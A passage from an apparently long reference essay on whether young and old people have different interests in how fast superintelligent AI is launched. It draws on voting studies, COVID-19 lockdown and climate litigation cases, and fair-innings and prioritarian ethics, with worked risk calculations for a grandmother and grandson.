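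Applied to AI, the model gives opposite predictions depending on which choice counts as the investment. If it is a pause, treatments are delayed early on and the benefit, a safer launch, comes later. The model then predicts that older people will vote against a pause, as the timing models imply. But if AI development is the investment, like a railway, the model predicts that older people will vote against AI, because it brings building sites, higher electricity bills and lost jobs now in return for prosperity in twenty years.

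Judging by the polls, AI is more like the railway, since few older Americans expect it to benefit them personally. Unless older voters come to believe that the treatments will arrive in time for them, the Swiss and German evidence does not support the claim that the old are natural allies of fast AI.

### Robots and the shortage of workers

An ageing population can also speed up automation without anyone voting for it. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared countries' use of industrial robots since the early 1990s with changes in the ratio of workers over 55 to younger ones. Countries that aged faster, such as South Korea, Japan and Germany, installed more robots. Ageing accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in robot use between countries.

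Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the link between ageing and robot adoption to a shortage of labour. Middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, and as they become scarce, their wages rise and employers have more reason to buy robots. The link was stronger in industries that rely more on middle-aged workers, which fits this explanation. To check that automation was not causing the ageing, they predicted each country's ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which robots could not have affected. They found the same pattern across areas of the United States.

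Ahlfeldt and colleagues cite the argument that older workers are slower to take up new technology because they have less time to benefit from learning it. Employers in an ageing country may thus be eager to adopt technology that their older workers are reluctant to use.

It is unclear how far the robot results apply to AI. Robots replaced middle-aged factory workers, while AI may be reducing employment mostly in desk jobs held by the young. An ageing country also has fewer people leaving university, so its employers may adopt AI to do work they can't find beginners for. The grandson would have much less to fear from that than from employers who could hire him but use AI instead.

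Adopting AI is also different from developing more powerful AI. A Japanese care home that buys software to schedule its nurses adds slightly to a developer's revenue but has almost no influence on when anyone launches a superintelligence. The labour shortage is therefore good evidence that ageing countries will use more automation, but only weak evidence that they will bring forward the launch date in the timing models.

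### Who decides how fast AI develops

Companies, not American voters, decide which AI systems to train and when to release them, within whatever limits governments set. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei were both born in the 1980s. In the timing models' 20 per cent example, purely selfish people of their age should want to wait about 12 years, so if their companies are in a hurry, their own remaining life expectancy is unlikely to be the reason. More plausible reasons are competition, profit, a lower estimate of the risk and a wish to help others.

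Officials can change AI rules quickly, and their ages explain little about what they do. In October 2023, Joe Biden, then 80, signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump, then 78, revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Elections affect AI mainly by choosing these officials, and voters usually have other issues in mind. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in the 2026 midterms, reports that most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. Fortune reports that young voters' main concerns were the economy and jobs, followed by health care and the war in Iran. Some of the worry about jobs may have been worry about AI, but a new member of Congress can't infer from votes cast over jobs how long to delay superintelligence.

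AI featured in some races through data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run it. In Ohio's Senate race, people who opposed building data centres in their own community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026). Brown also led by a wide margin among younger voters. Fortune reports that a candidate who had promised a freeze on data centres won the race for Texas governor, even though Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, had spent at least $225 million in the state.

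These results are weak evidence of an age divide over AI. Younger voters chose Democrats almost everywhere, so they would probably have chosen Brown whatever he thought of data centres. People can also oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having a view on AI. A freeze in one state might move construction to another, though freezes in many states could slow the industry by limiting its computing power.

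Age is more likely to affect AI policy through party choice. In CIRCLE's early figures, 59 per cent of voters aged 30 to 44 chose a Democrat for the House, compared with 49 per cent of those aged 45 to 64 and 47 per cent of those over 65. The later figure for under-30s was 66 per cent. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too quickly, so young people's votes may have helped the more cautious party, even if AI did not affect their choice.

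Higher youth turnout would have strengthened this effect only slightly. The Democrats won both houses of Congress without it, and their national vote share would have been about one and a half points higher if under-30s had voted at the same rate as everyone else and their split between the parties had stayed the same (this reference's own calculation).

### Is fast AI a case of rule by the old?

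Critics of ageing electorates sometimes speak of gerontocracy, or rule by the old. The term fits only if many voters and senators are old, older people want something different from the young, and policy follows older people's wishes.

On AI, the evidence goes against the second condition. Older Americans are at least as likely as younger ones to say that AI is moving too fast, and in some polls they are more supportive of safety rules. Governments that followed their wishes would be slowing AI down. If American policy has favoured speed, it has gone against what every age group says it wants, which is a failure of democracy but not one that favours the old.

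In the timing models' 20 per cent example, even a House member of median age who cared only about their own survival should want to wait about six years, and a senator of median age between three and four. Young voters also do not necessarily want young lawmakers. In Ohio, they backed a 73-year-old candidate over his 59-year-old Republican opponent.

Generations suggests that complaints about gerontocracy may really be about voter engagement, since older people have more influence partly because they are more likely to vote. This is largely true for adults under 30, but people under 18 cannot vote. In the median-voter calculation, their exclusion takes away more influence than low turnout does.

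In MIT Technology Review's *Longer, healthier lives will spark a new generational conflict* (2019), the philosopher Rebecca Roache points out that people between 45 and 65 hold most of the power in society, partly because illness and social pressure push older people aside. If medicine kept 80-year-olds as fit as today's 50-year-olds, they might keep the top jobs, and each new generation could be poorer and less powerful than the last.

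This would give the young a reason to be wary of the treatments that make the old want AI sooner, and the timing models leave it out. The burden would be uneven, though. Someone who is 20 today might wait decades longer for promotion but could then hold the job for far longer too. People born after the treatments arrived would have to wait behind everyone already alive.

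## Earlier conflicts between age groups over COVID-19 and climate

Governments have already had to choose between policies that helped one age group at another's expense. Many young people lost their work in the lockdowns of 2020, which were meant to protect people much older than them. Under climate policy, older people pay now for benefits that many of them won't live to see. If people generally side with their own age group, young and old should have disagreed about both policies.

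### How much more dangerous COVID-19 was for the old

*Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (Levin, Hanage and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies from many countries and estimated that, before vaccines, an infected person's risk of dying doubled with about every six years of age. The next table applies the paper's formula to three ages. The last column multiplies each risk by remaining life expectancy in the 2024 U.S. life table.

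| Age | Chance of death if infected in 2020 | Average loss of life from one infection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.006% | 1 day |
| 50 | 0.2% | 26 days |
| 80 | 8% | 9 months |

An 80-year-old infected with COVID-19 was about 1,400 times as likely to die as an infected 20-year-old. Infection shortened an 80-year-old's life by about nine months on average, more than 200 times the loss for a 20-year-old. The nine-month estimate is probably too high, because many of the people who died were already in worse health than others their age.

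### A model of who wanted which lockdown

The economists Glover, Heathcote, Krueger and Ríos-Rull (2020) modelled the resulting conflict in *Health versus Wealth*. Their model contains retired people and younger workers, who work either in a basic sector, which includes food and health care, or in a luxury sector, which includes restaurants and entertainment. People can catch the virus at work, while shopping, at home or in hospital.

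The government decides how much of the luxury sector to close and for how long. Closures prevent infections but put the sector's workers out of work. The government can tax people who are still working to support those who aren't, but these transfers are costly, so it does not fully compensate the unemployed. Retired people gain most from a closure, and workers in the closed businesses lose most.

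In the model, a life is worth $11.5 million, or about $515,000 for each remaining year. That is roughly eleven times an average American's yearly consumption, compared with six times in Charles Jones's work on AI. At that value, and without discounting future years, a lockdown that spared someone a 50% chance of infection would be worth about a week's consumption to a 20-year-old, five months' to a 50-year-old and four and a half years' to an 80-year-old (this reference's own calculation). A 20-year-old waiter who expected to lose two months' pay from the lockdown should have opposed it if he was thinking only of himself.

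Glover and colleagues then worked out what a government should do if it counted everyone's welfare. In April 2020 they concluded that the existing American closures were too extensive, but that a partial shutdown should continue through July. All groups would want a longer and stricter shutdown if a vaccine was close, especially retired people.

The model divides people into workers and retirees, which hides much of the conflict. A 64-year-old shop assistant counts as young in the model but was about 200 times as likely to die from a COVID-19 infection as a 20-year-old colleague.

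### What people of different ages supported

Surveys from the first weeks of the pandemic show much less conflict than the model predicts. In a British YouGov poll on 24 March 2020, the day after the government announced a national lockdown, 93 per cent of adults supported it. Even if the other 7 per cent had all been under 35, about three-quarters of that age group would still have supported it.

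Older people were not especially cautious for their level of risk either. *Elderly people and responses to COVID-19 in 27 countries* (Daoust, 2020) used surveys that asked roughly 70,000 people whether they would isolate themselves and whether they followed health advice. The oldest respondents answered much like people in their fifties and sixties, although an 80-year-old was about eleven times as likely to die from an infection as a 60-year-old.

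In the United States, party mattered more than age in how people responded to COVID-19. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans in late March 2020 and found that party predicted behaviour, attitudes and policy preferences more consistently than anything else they measured. Republicans were less worried about the virus and less likely to follow official health advice, even though Republican voters were older on average.

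In a six-country survey by Belot and colleagues in spring 2020, young people reported the largest changes to their lives and the most economic and psychological harm. They may have accepted COVID-19 restrictions for their relatives' sake, or because they overestimated the danger to themselves. They also had reason to expect the restrictions to be short. The surveys are therefore good evidence that young people will accept sacrifices for a few weeks, but weaker evidence about whether they would do so for years.

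### Paying for a climate one will not live to see

A carbon tax whose benefits arrived in thirty years would have almost no support among 80-year-olds if voters thought only of themselves. Ahlfeldt and colleagues note that this kind of age gap in support would disappear if voters were altruistic, because older voters would count the benefits to the young as well as their own.

The gap between 20- and 80-year-olds in Swiss votes on environmental protection is only ten points, although their chances of living another thirty years differ by about 95 points. Factors other than the number of years voters have left must therefore mostly decide these votes.

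Support for environmental protection also varies with year of birth. After adjusting for age, Ahlfeldt and colleagues found that baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, were more inclined to support it than the generations before or after them. People born since 1965 were more like those born before the boomers. It is therefore unclear whether today's young Swiss are a greener generation, and some of their support may fade as they age.

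Milfont and colleagues (2021) used New Zealand surveys that followed the same people over time and covered 56,513 adults from 2009 to 2018. Younger people were more likely to believe that climate change is real and that humans cause it. But belief rose at about the same rate in every age group, which would be surprising if growing older made people doubt climate change. The age gap seems to come mainly from when people were born, although a strong upward trend could hide a small effect of ageing.

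Many of the Swiss votes were about measures that someone had to pay for, whereas the other study was about beliefs. Ageing might make people less willing to pay without changing their beliefs, which would fit both studies.

Young people don't always vote for climate measures that would cost them money. In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have made petrol and flights more expensive. A poll by the Tamedia newspaper group found that voters under 35 had rejected it more often than those over 65. This is only one poll about one vote, but it suggests that young people also have short-term interests.

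Voting for environmental protection does not prove that young people are acting out of self-interest. In the published version of their study, Ahlfeldt and colleagues classify it as favouring all generations in the future, unlike higher unemployment benefits, which favour the young now. A 20-year-old who votes for it may be thinking of herself at 60 or of people born after her death.

### The German ruling of 2021

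Young people have sometimes gone to court after losing votes on climate policy. Germany's 2019 climate law required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. It set yearly limits for each sector of the economy until then, but none for later years. The law required the government to set further limits only once, in 2025, although Germany had committed itself to becoming climate neutral by 2050.

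Several groups challenged the law. Germanwatch's *Historic win for climate constitutional complaint* (2021), a statement by campaigners who backed the case, describes one complaint by nine young people. Other complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The groups mainly argued that the state had failed in its duty to protect their lives, health and property from climate change.

The judges rejected that argument. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the state does have such a duty, but lawmakers have leeway in how to fulfil it and had not clearly exceeded that leeway. Official advisers had calculated that by 2030 the law would let Germany use up most of its remaining carbon budget, the total amount it can still emit if warming is to stay within a given limit. The court considered that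 calculation too uncertain to make the law unconstitutional.

The complainants won on a different argument, about freedom. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, and the constitution requires Germany to reach climate neutrality eventually. The more Germans emit before 2030, the faster they will have to cut emissions afterwards, and very fast cuts could severely restrict how people travel, work and heat their homes. The Federal Constitutional Court held that one generation may not use up much of the carbon budget while making little effort to reduce emissions, and leave the next to make drastic cuts.

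The court ordered parliament to specify in more detail, by 31 December 2022, how emissions would fall after 2030. It did not order larger cuts before 2030, but within two months of the ruling parliament raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent, set a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it weakened the law by no longer holding each sector, such as transport, to its own yearly limit.

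### Held v. Montana

In 2020, sixteen people aged 2 to 18 sued Montana, whose constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". State law required agencies to study the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines before approving them, but barred the agencies from considering greenhouse gases. The plaintiffs argued that this ban violated their constitutional right. They also wanted the state to draw up a plan to reduce its emissions, but the judge dismissed that request before the trial.

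After a seven-day trial, the judge ruled in August 2023 that the ban was unconstitutional and ordered the state to stop applying it. She also struck down a provision that limited what courts could do about projects challenged over their climate effects. According to University College Cork's *Held v Montana*, the state did not defend that provision on appeal. The state argued instead that the plaintiffs had not shown that the ban caused their injuries or that lifting it would help them.

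The Montana Supreme Court upheld the ruling by six votes to one in December 2024. Its *Synopsis of the Case* (2024) explains that the right to a healthful environment includes a stable climate. The majority rejected the argument that the state could ignore its emissions because they would make no difference to the world total, but did not decide whether any particular project needs a study of its emissions. The dissenting judge thought the case should never have gone ahead, because the plaintiffs' injury was abstract and no different from everyone else's.

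Lawmakers responded within months. *Montana Supreme Court Denies Held Plaintiffs’ Bid to Block Laws Enacted by 2025 Legislature* (Eggert, 2025) describes three laws that the governor signed in May 2025. The first requires agencies to list large projects' emissions of six greenhouse gases, but under it those emissions "will not be regulated". It also excludes emissions from extracting, processing and transporting fossil fuels. The second removes large parts of the environmental review law, and the third forbids air quality standards stricter than federal ones.

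In December 2025, thirteen of the original plaintiffs asked the state's highest court to strike down the new laws without a trial, arguing that every additional ton of emissions made their injuries worse. The judges refused, partly because the plaintiffs had waited seven months to ask, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Held v. State*. The plaintiffs and three others started again in a lower court in January 2026.

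Much of the new case has so far been about procedure. The Climate Litigation Database shows that the lower court refused in May to let three chambers of commerce join the case and refused in June to move it to another county. The state is trying to appeal the refusal to move the case, and the judge has not yet decided whether to dismiss part of it, according to *Montana Youth Enforce Supreme Court Climate Victory*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Our Children's Trust. In June 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by 22 young people against President Trump's energy policies because courts lacked the power to grant what the plaintiffs asked for, according to Montana Public Radio's *Appeals court rejects challenge to Trump energy policies* (2026).

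The German and Montana courts both relied on rights that belong to people of all ages. Being young strengthened the German complainants' argument, because they would live through more of the years after 2030.

### Applying these lessons to AI

During the 2020 lockdowns, young people gave up work and social contact mainly to protect the old. Under an AI pause, older people would instead give up possible treatments mainly to protect the young. A 20 per cent risk of catastrophe shortens a 20-year-old's life by about twelve years on average and an 80-year-old's by about two. In the pandemic, older people could also stay at home until a vaccine came, and lockdowns did not hold back a cure, as an AI pause might.

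The weak link between self-interest and opinion probably carries over to AI. Views on lockdown hardly varied with age, even though COVID-19 was 1,400 times as dangerous at 80 as at 20. With AI, the largest age difference in the life table is smaller, a 65-fold gap in the yearly chance of death, and both the catastrophe and the cures are still hypothetical. Party and beliefs about AI's danger are therefore likely to divide people more than age does, as they already do in American polls.

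Lessons from people's willingness to make sacrifices for another age group are harder to apply to AI. In 2020, hospitals were visibly filling up, and families could protect their oldest members by staying away from them. Governments could also loosen the rules, watch what happened and tighten them again. An AI catastrophe would harm people of all ages at once, so younger people could not protect older relatives by keeping their distance, and nobody would get a second attempt. If younger and older people care about each other, both have more reason to want a safe launch than their own prospects alone would give them.

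Climate policy resembles an AI pause in that people give something up early for a later benefit. But climate harm builds up gradually, and lawmakers can correct a weak target, as Germany did, whereas they could not correct a failed AI launch. The modest age gap in Swiss environmental votes suggests that many older people would accept some sacrifice for a distant benefit. It is weak evidence of whether they would give up a treatment that might save their own lives, because a carbon tax doesn't require that.

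The argument that won in Germany would be difficult to use against AI companies. It relied on a constitutional duty to protect the climate and on a limited carbon budget, which one generation could use up, leaving too little for the next. The risk of launching AI is not a fixed quantity like that budget. A complaint about catastrophe would be closer to the argument that failed, that the state was not protecting people's lives, because the judges gave lawmakers broad discretion over how to do so.

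Part of the German court's reasoning would help opponents of a fast launch. Where the science is uncertain, the Federal Constitutional Court requires lawmakers to consider even indications of serious or irreversible harm, if they are reliable enough. The court derived this duty from the constitution's environmental article, so it would apply to AI only if judges extended it. An 80-year-old could also use the same reasoning to oppose a pause, since dying while she waits for a treatment would be irreversible.

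Lawsuits are also slow. The first Montana case took nearly five years, and lawmakers passed new laws less than five months after the final ruling. The plaintiffs had evidence of harm that had already begun, such as wildfire smoke, but people suing over a future AI catastrophe would not. The dissenting judge's objection would also apply more strongly to them, because the danger they described would threaten everyone alike.

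## Ethical arguments for giving young or old lives more weight

When one launch date for AI suits the young and another suits the old, someone has to decide whose interests count for more. Philosophers and health economists have debated a similar question for decades, usually for cases where two patients need a treatment and there is only enough for one.

### A fair share of life

Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, imagines one available place on a dialysis programme and two patients, a 70-year-old widower who lives alone and a 40-year-old mother of three. Many people would save the mother. Harris begins with the case against choosing by age, which is that everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life, however long it turns out to be, and suffers the same injustice if someone cuts it short. If fire trapped a class of students aged 17 to 55, he thinks there would be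 something unfair about saving them in order of age.

On the fair innings view, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, which Harris takes to be seventy years. People who die sooner miss part of their share. Years after seventy are a bonus, which people may have to give up if that is the only way to help someone else reach seventy.

The fair innings argument is hard to limit to the old. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old can argue that, from her position, forty years is already a good innings. If that argument works at every age, rescuers should always save the younger person. Harris considers a reply that compares living a full lifespan to running a mile. Most people need about seven minutes to run a mile, so a runner who gets four minutes has no fairer chance than one who gets three. He finds the comparison only partly convincing, because people value extra years even if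 they never complete a full lifespan. He settles for a vague boundary, under which rescuers who cannot save everyone may prefer someone who clearly has most of life ahead to someone who is clearly old, but should otherwise ignore age.

The health economist Alan Williams quantified the fair innings argument in 1997. He counted years of good health over a whole life, so a person who had been ill since childhood could reach seventy without having had a fair innings. He accepted that this approach would disadvantage old people more than a policy of maximizing total health would.

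According to Holm's *The Contested Value of Life* (2024), Harris later rejected the fair innings argument completely and held that age should make no difference, so rescuers should save as many lives as they can. Holm objects that saved lives are hard to count. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, people pumped air into patients' lungs by hand, so each change of shift could count as saving the same child again.

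The fair innings argument gives the grandson's interests more weight in deciding when to launch AI, because his grandmother has already had her seventy years and a launch today would put his chance of reaching seventy at risk. But Harris meant the argument for emergencies in which only one of two people can be saved, and a launch might save both. The argument also does not determine how small the risk to the grandson would have to be before his grandmother's near-certain death during a delay mattered more.

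### Ages that everyone passes through

Britain's National Health Service used to deny dialysis to many patients over 65. Few people would defend a hospital that refused it to patients of one race. Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, argues that rationing by age differs from rationing by race because people who live long enough belong to every age group in turn, so a rule that treats people differently by age can still treat them equally over their whole lives.

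Daniels compares health insurance to a savings plan, in which people pay in more than they use when young and use more than they pay in when old. Someone planning a lifetime's care without knowing how healthy or rich they would be might reserve expensive life-extending treatment for their younger years. That would give them the best chance of a normal lifespan, and they could spend the savings on help at home in old age. Daniels thinks that if this plan is sensible for one life, a society may adopt it for everyone. Critics reply that a prudent planner might leave very little for old age, and that such neglect would be unjust even if everybody went through it.

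The argument works only if the rule stays in place as people age, but an AI launch would happen only once. If a government hurries for the sake of the old, the young run a risk now and get longer lives in return only if the launch succeeds. After a catastrophe, they would never grow old and would get nothing in return. If a government waits for the sake of the young, the people who die during the wait also get nothing in return, because no pause in AI protected them when they were young. The timing of AI is a question of fairness between people born at different times, which Daniels treats as a separate problem.

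We can still use part of his method by imagining someone who must choose a launch date without knowing whether they are 20 or 80. If they want the best chance of living to see a safe launch, they should choose a delay of about nine months in the timing models' 20 per cent example, the same delay that suits a grandmother and grandson who care about each other as much as themselves. If they most want to reach seventy, they should wait far longer, because an 80-year-old has already done so and a 20-year-old might not. Imagining oneself at each age makes the choice impartial, but the best delay still depends on what one thinks a long life is worth.

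### Four ways to judge who is worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view generally favours an earlier launch because it gives extra weight to the poor, the ill and the old, who have the most reason to hurry.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth doesn't give them more reason to wait. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, though the gap in average years left is much smaller. His argument assumes that the new medicine would reach poor countries quickly. If it took decades, their citizens would share the risk of an early launch and get much less of the benefit.

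Length of life can itself make a person better or worse off, and Bostrom considers four ways to measure it.

| Who counts as worse off | Whose interests gain weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | The old and the seriously ill | Sooner |
| People who have lived fewer years so far | The young | Later |
| People whose whole lives will be shorter | In rich countries, mostly older people, according to Bostrom | Sooner |
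| People who have not yet had a "full cup" of about seventy years | The young and middle-aged | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the standard based on years already lived, using an example of two people with the same genetic disease. One is 10 and the other 20, and both will die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. The 10-year-old has lived half as long, but Bostrom finds it implausible that this gives him the stronger claim. Their claims seem equal, or the 20-year-old's may be stronger because she would die sooner without treatment.

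The example works because both patients face lives of the same total length. This also makes it less useful as a guide to AI, since a failed launch would end the grandson's life at 20 and his grandmother's at 80. Someone who puts the grandson first may be thinking of how short his whole life would be, and the example is not an argument against that reason.

Whole lives are therefore the more plausible measure, but they probably don't favour the old. Bostrom expects people who are now around 80 to have the shortest lives in rich countries, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. At 2024 American death rates, the order is reversed. On average, 20-year-olds would live to 79.7, 50-year-olds to 82.0 and 80-year-olds, who have already escaped an early death, to 89.4. Medical progress would have to add almost ten years to the average 20-year-old's life to close the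 gap with 80-year-olds. American life expectancy at birth has risen by only about nine years since 1965.

On ordinary forecasts, this standard may well give more weight to the young and favour a later launch. It would favour the old if medicine were going to cure ageing within a few decades even without advanced AI. Today's 80-year-olds would then be among the last people to die after a normal lifespan, and so unlucky compared with nearly everyone younger.

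### Is a life full at seventy?

On the full-cup view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. A successful AI launch would then be worth less, because much of its value lies in very long lives. Old people would have almost nothing to gain from living longer or to lose by dying sooner. Young people could still lose many of their first seventy years, and a prioritarian would give their interests extra weight for that reason.

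Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with what usually comes with it. Many people over seventy are ill, lonely or in pain, and have little to look forward to, so it is unsurprising if more years like that have limited appeal. If medicine restored their strength and their friends lived on too, he sees no reason why life should stop being worth having at seventy. He adds that even the hospital patients over 80 whom Tsevat and colleagues interviewed were mostly unwilling to give up much time for better health.

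This is a strong argument about the value of more life to the grandmother. The best defence of the full cup accepts it but limits what she may ask of other people. Harris describes a full life partly in terms of its stages, such as growing up, working and growing old. The grandmother has been through them, and a failed launch would take nearly all of them from her grandson. She can want another thirty years very much and still have a weaker claim to them than he has to his first seventy, because people who haven't yet had a full life should come first.

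Defended this way, the full cup argument becomes a version of fair innings. It implies that other people should take smaller risks to provide years after seventy, but no longer that those years are worthless.

### Adding up benefits or favouring the worse off

Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) show in *Fair innings?* that prioritarianism can give fair innings a mathematical basis without a cut-off at seventy. They compare prioritarianism with utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's expected lifetime well-being and weights each unit equally. Prioritarian rules give a unit less weight the more well-being a person's life already contains.

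A case from the philosopher Greg Bognar illustrates the difference. A drug would give ten healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either patient. A prioritarian prefers the 20-year-old, who would otherwise have had only twenty years of life. If a year counts half as much for someone who has lived twice as long, which is the paper's moderate degree of priority, the ten years are worth about three times as much when the 20-year-old gets them.

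Adler and colleagues prove that if two people differ only in age, and a safety measure would raise their expected well-being equally, both of the prioritarian rules they study favour the younger one. Using the value of a statistical life does not always favour the younger person, because that value also depends on what people can afford at each age.

They then applied the rules to American incomes and death rates. Under the utilitarian and prioritarian rules, reducing a person's risk of death was worth less the older they were. The rules differed much more in how they treated income. By the value of a statistical life, protecting someone near the top of the income distribution was generally worth over twenty times as much as protecting someone near the bottom, while under the moderate prioritarian rules income made almost no difference.

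Adding up years can also produce strange results. Harris points out that it would favour giving 121,000 people one extra month each over giving 1,000 people ten extra years each, because the total is slightly larger.

### One launch, seven rules

The paper deals with small changes in risk, whereas an AI launch could end or greatly lengthen every life at once. An example shows how much the choice of rule matters in that case. Suppose that without new medicine the grandson would live to 80 and the grandmother to 90, close to the averages for their ages, and that AI would add thirty years to each life. Developers could launch it today, at some risk of killing both, or wait until it is perfectly safe, just after the grandmother dies at 90.

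If the risk today is 20 per cent, an immediate launch raises her expected years left from 10 to 32 and lowers his from 90 to 72. The table gives the highest risk at which each rule favours launching today. The prioritarian rows use the moderate degree of priority described above. All figures for the example are this reference's own calculations.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk | Verdict at 20% |
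|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives, whatever their length | 50% | Launch |
| Prioritarian, by expected years left | 50% | Launch |
| Utilitarian, adding up expected years | 23% | Launch |
| Prioritarian, by expected length of whole life | 23% | Launch |
| Prioritarian, by actual length of whole life | 14% | Wait |
| A year for him counts four times as much, because she has lived four times as long | 7.5% | Wait |
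| Full cup, counting only years up to seventy | None | Wait |

Harris's later view, that age should make no difference, is among those that most favour speed. By his count, waiting saves one life for certain, while launching today has an 80 per cent chance of saving two. A milder full-cup rule, which gives years after seventy half weight, would allow a risk of about 17 per cent.

The two prioritarian rules about whole lives disagree because one is based on people's prospects and the other on how their lives turn out. With a launch today, the grandson's life expectancy is 92, slightly longer than his grandmother would live if they waited, so he is not badly off judged by his prospects. But he will either reach 110 or die at 20, and dying at 20 is by far the worst outcome for either of them.

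Adler and colleagues explain that each approach has a drawback. A rule based on actual lives can forbid a gamble that everyone affected would accept. Suppose the choice were to launch now or never, and success gave both people another 1,400 years. Both would gain on average at any risk up to about 96 per cent, but the rule would forbid any risk above 79 per cent.

A rule based on prospects can instead choose a lottery whose possible results are all worse than a certain alternative. It would prefer tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets 80 years and which gets 40 over guaranteeing one person 81 years and the other 41, because the toss gives each person an expected 60 years.

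For AI, the rule based on actual lives seems the better guide to what would be lost, because in a catastrophe everyone would fare worse than their average prospects. But the rule based on prospects respects what people would choose for themselves. If both the grandmother and the grandson would take a gamble, anyone who wants to overrule them needs a further reason, such as the interests of people not yet born.

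### What the public thinks

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked Americans to choose between hypothetical government programmes that would save people of different ages. The typical respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving seven or eight 60-year-olds. A 20-year-old has about two and a half times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so respondents favoured the young by much more than remaining years alone would explain.

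Older respondents gave much the same answers as younger ones, which suggests that people were making a moral judgement rather than favouring their own age group. Men and people with degrees favoured the young more strongly than others did.

However, the answers do not fit a simple fair innings rule. Respondents valued a 30-year-old most, as much as eleven 60-year-olds, and a 20-year-old as much as about eight. The stronger degree of priority that Adler and colleagues tested, applied to years of life, would also make a 20-year-old worth about eight 60-year-olds, but a 30-year-old worth only four or five. Respondents may have valued 30-year-olds more because they were thinking of people with small children to bring up.

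A much larger study came from the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published an analysis of about 40 million decisions by players in more than 200 countries and territories. Players tended to spare the young over the old, and only their preferences for saving people over animals and more lives over fewer were stronger. This preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. The players were volunteers, many of them young men, so the results do not represent any country's population.

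If the grandson's life were given eight times the weight of his grandmother's, in line with the public's preferences, a rule that counts lives would accept a risk of only 11 per cent instead of 50. But both studies were about old people with ordinary life expectancies. Someone who would save one 20-year-old rather than eight 60-year-olds might answer differently if the 60-year-olds were about to become young again.

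### Age weights in measures of disease

Public health researchers once built a preference for certain ages into official statistics. The Global Burden of Disease study, which began in the early 1990s, measures the harm from each illness in disability-adjusted life years, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. The original version weighted each year by the age at which a person would have lived it. The weight rose from zero at birth to a peak of about 1.5 at age 25, then fell to about 0.5 at 80.

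The weights favored young and middle-aged adults because they support children and old people, so their illness harms others too. Christopher Murray, who led the work, argued that the weights were unfair to no one because people pass through all the ages over a lifetime, an argument close to Daniels's. Critics objected that the weights valued people for their usefulness. The researchers dropped the weights in the 2010 edition of the study, after consulting philosophers and economists.

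Since then, a healthy year has counted the same at every age. A young person's death still counts for more than an old person's, because the young person loses more years.

In the example of the grandmother and grandson, applying the old weights to a rule that adds up years of life would cut the highest acceptable risk from 23 to 9 per cent. Most of the drop comes from the very low value given to the grandmother's extra years after 90, which rests on the assumption that people of that age depend on others. If AI made her fit enough to work and look after great-grandchildren, the original reason for the weights would no longer support counting her years for less.

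### The charge of age discrimination

Giving the grandson's interests more weight because he is 20 looks like discrimination. Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* treats the fair innings argument as an attempt at an "egalitarian justification of ageism". A German government commission on self-driving cars ruled in 2017 that designers must not program them to choose victims by age. If car designers may not favor people by age, it is hard to see why a government may do so when it decides how fast to develop AI.

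American law has treated age differently from race. In 1976, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts rule that state police officers must retire at 50, partly because old people did not have the same history of deliberate unequal treatment as racial minorities. Such a history is relevant to how closely courts should examine a law, but a law can be unfair to a group that doesn't have one.

The usual defence of treating ages differently, Daniels's reply that everyone gets old, fails for an event that happens only once. Prioritarians have a better answer, because their rules concern the length of a person's whole life, and age is only a clue to that. A 50-year-old with a fatal disease could take priority over a healthy 30-year-old who is likely to live to 85. The same reasoning would give more weight to people of any age in groups whose members die early, such as American Indian and Alaska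 Native men. But a government choosing a launch date would know people's ages much better than how long they were likely to live, so old people could fairly complain that it was judging them by their age.

Another reply is that no launch date is neutral between young and old. Daniels describes a health service with a limited budget. It can deny several expensive treatments to everyone over seventy, or it can ignore age, but then it can afford only one such treatment or must distribute them by lottery. The plan without an age limit gives younger people a smaller chance of reaching old age. Similarly, a fast launch puts more years of young people's lives at risk, while a slow one means more old people die before it happens, even if nobody mentions age.

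The charge of age discrimination is therefore strong against a formula that explicitly weights people's interests by age, but weak against a pause itself. If the risk were high enough, a government could defend a pause while counting every year of life equally. Older people would then have no more reason to call the pause discriminatory than younger people would have to object to a launch that passed the same test.

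### What counts as a normal span

The fair innings view depends on the idea of a normal lifespan. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* (2008) argues that if medicine can slow ageing, only medical progress will limit how long people live. There would then be no normal lifespan, and no basis for denying people care because they had exceeded it.

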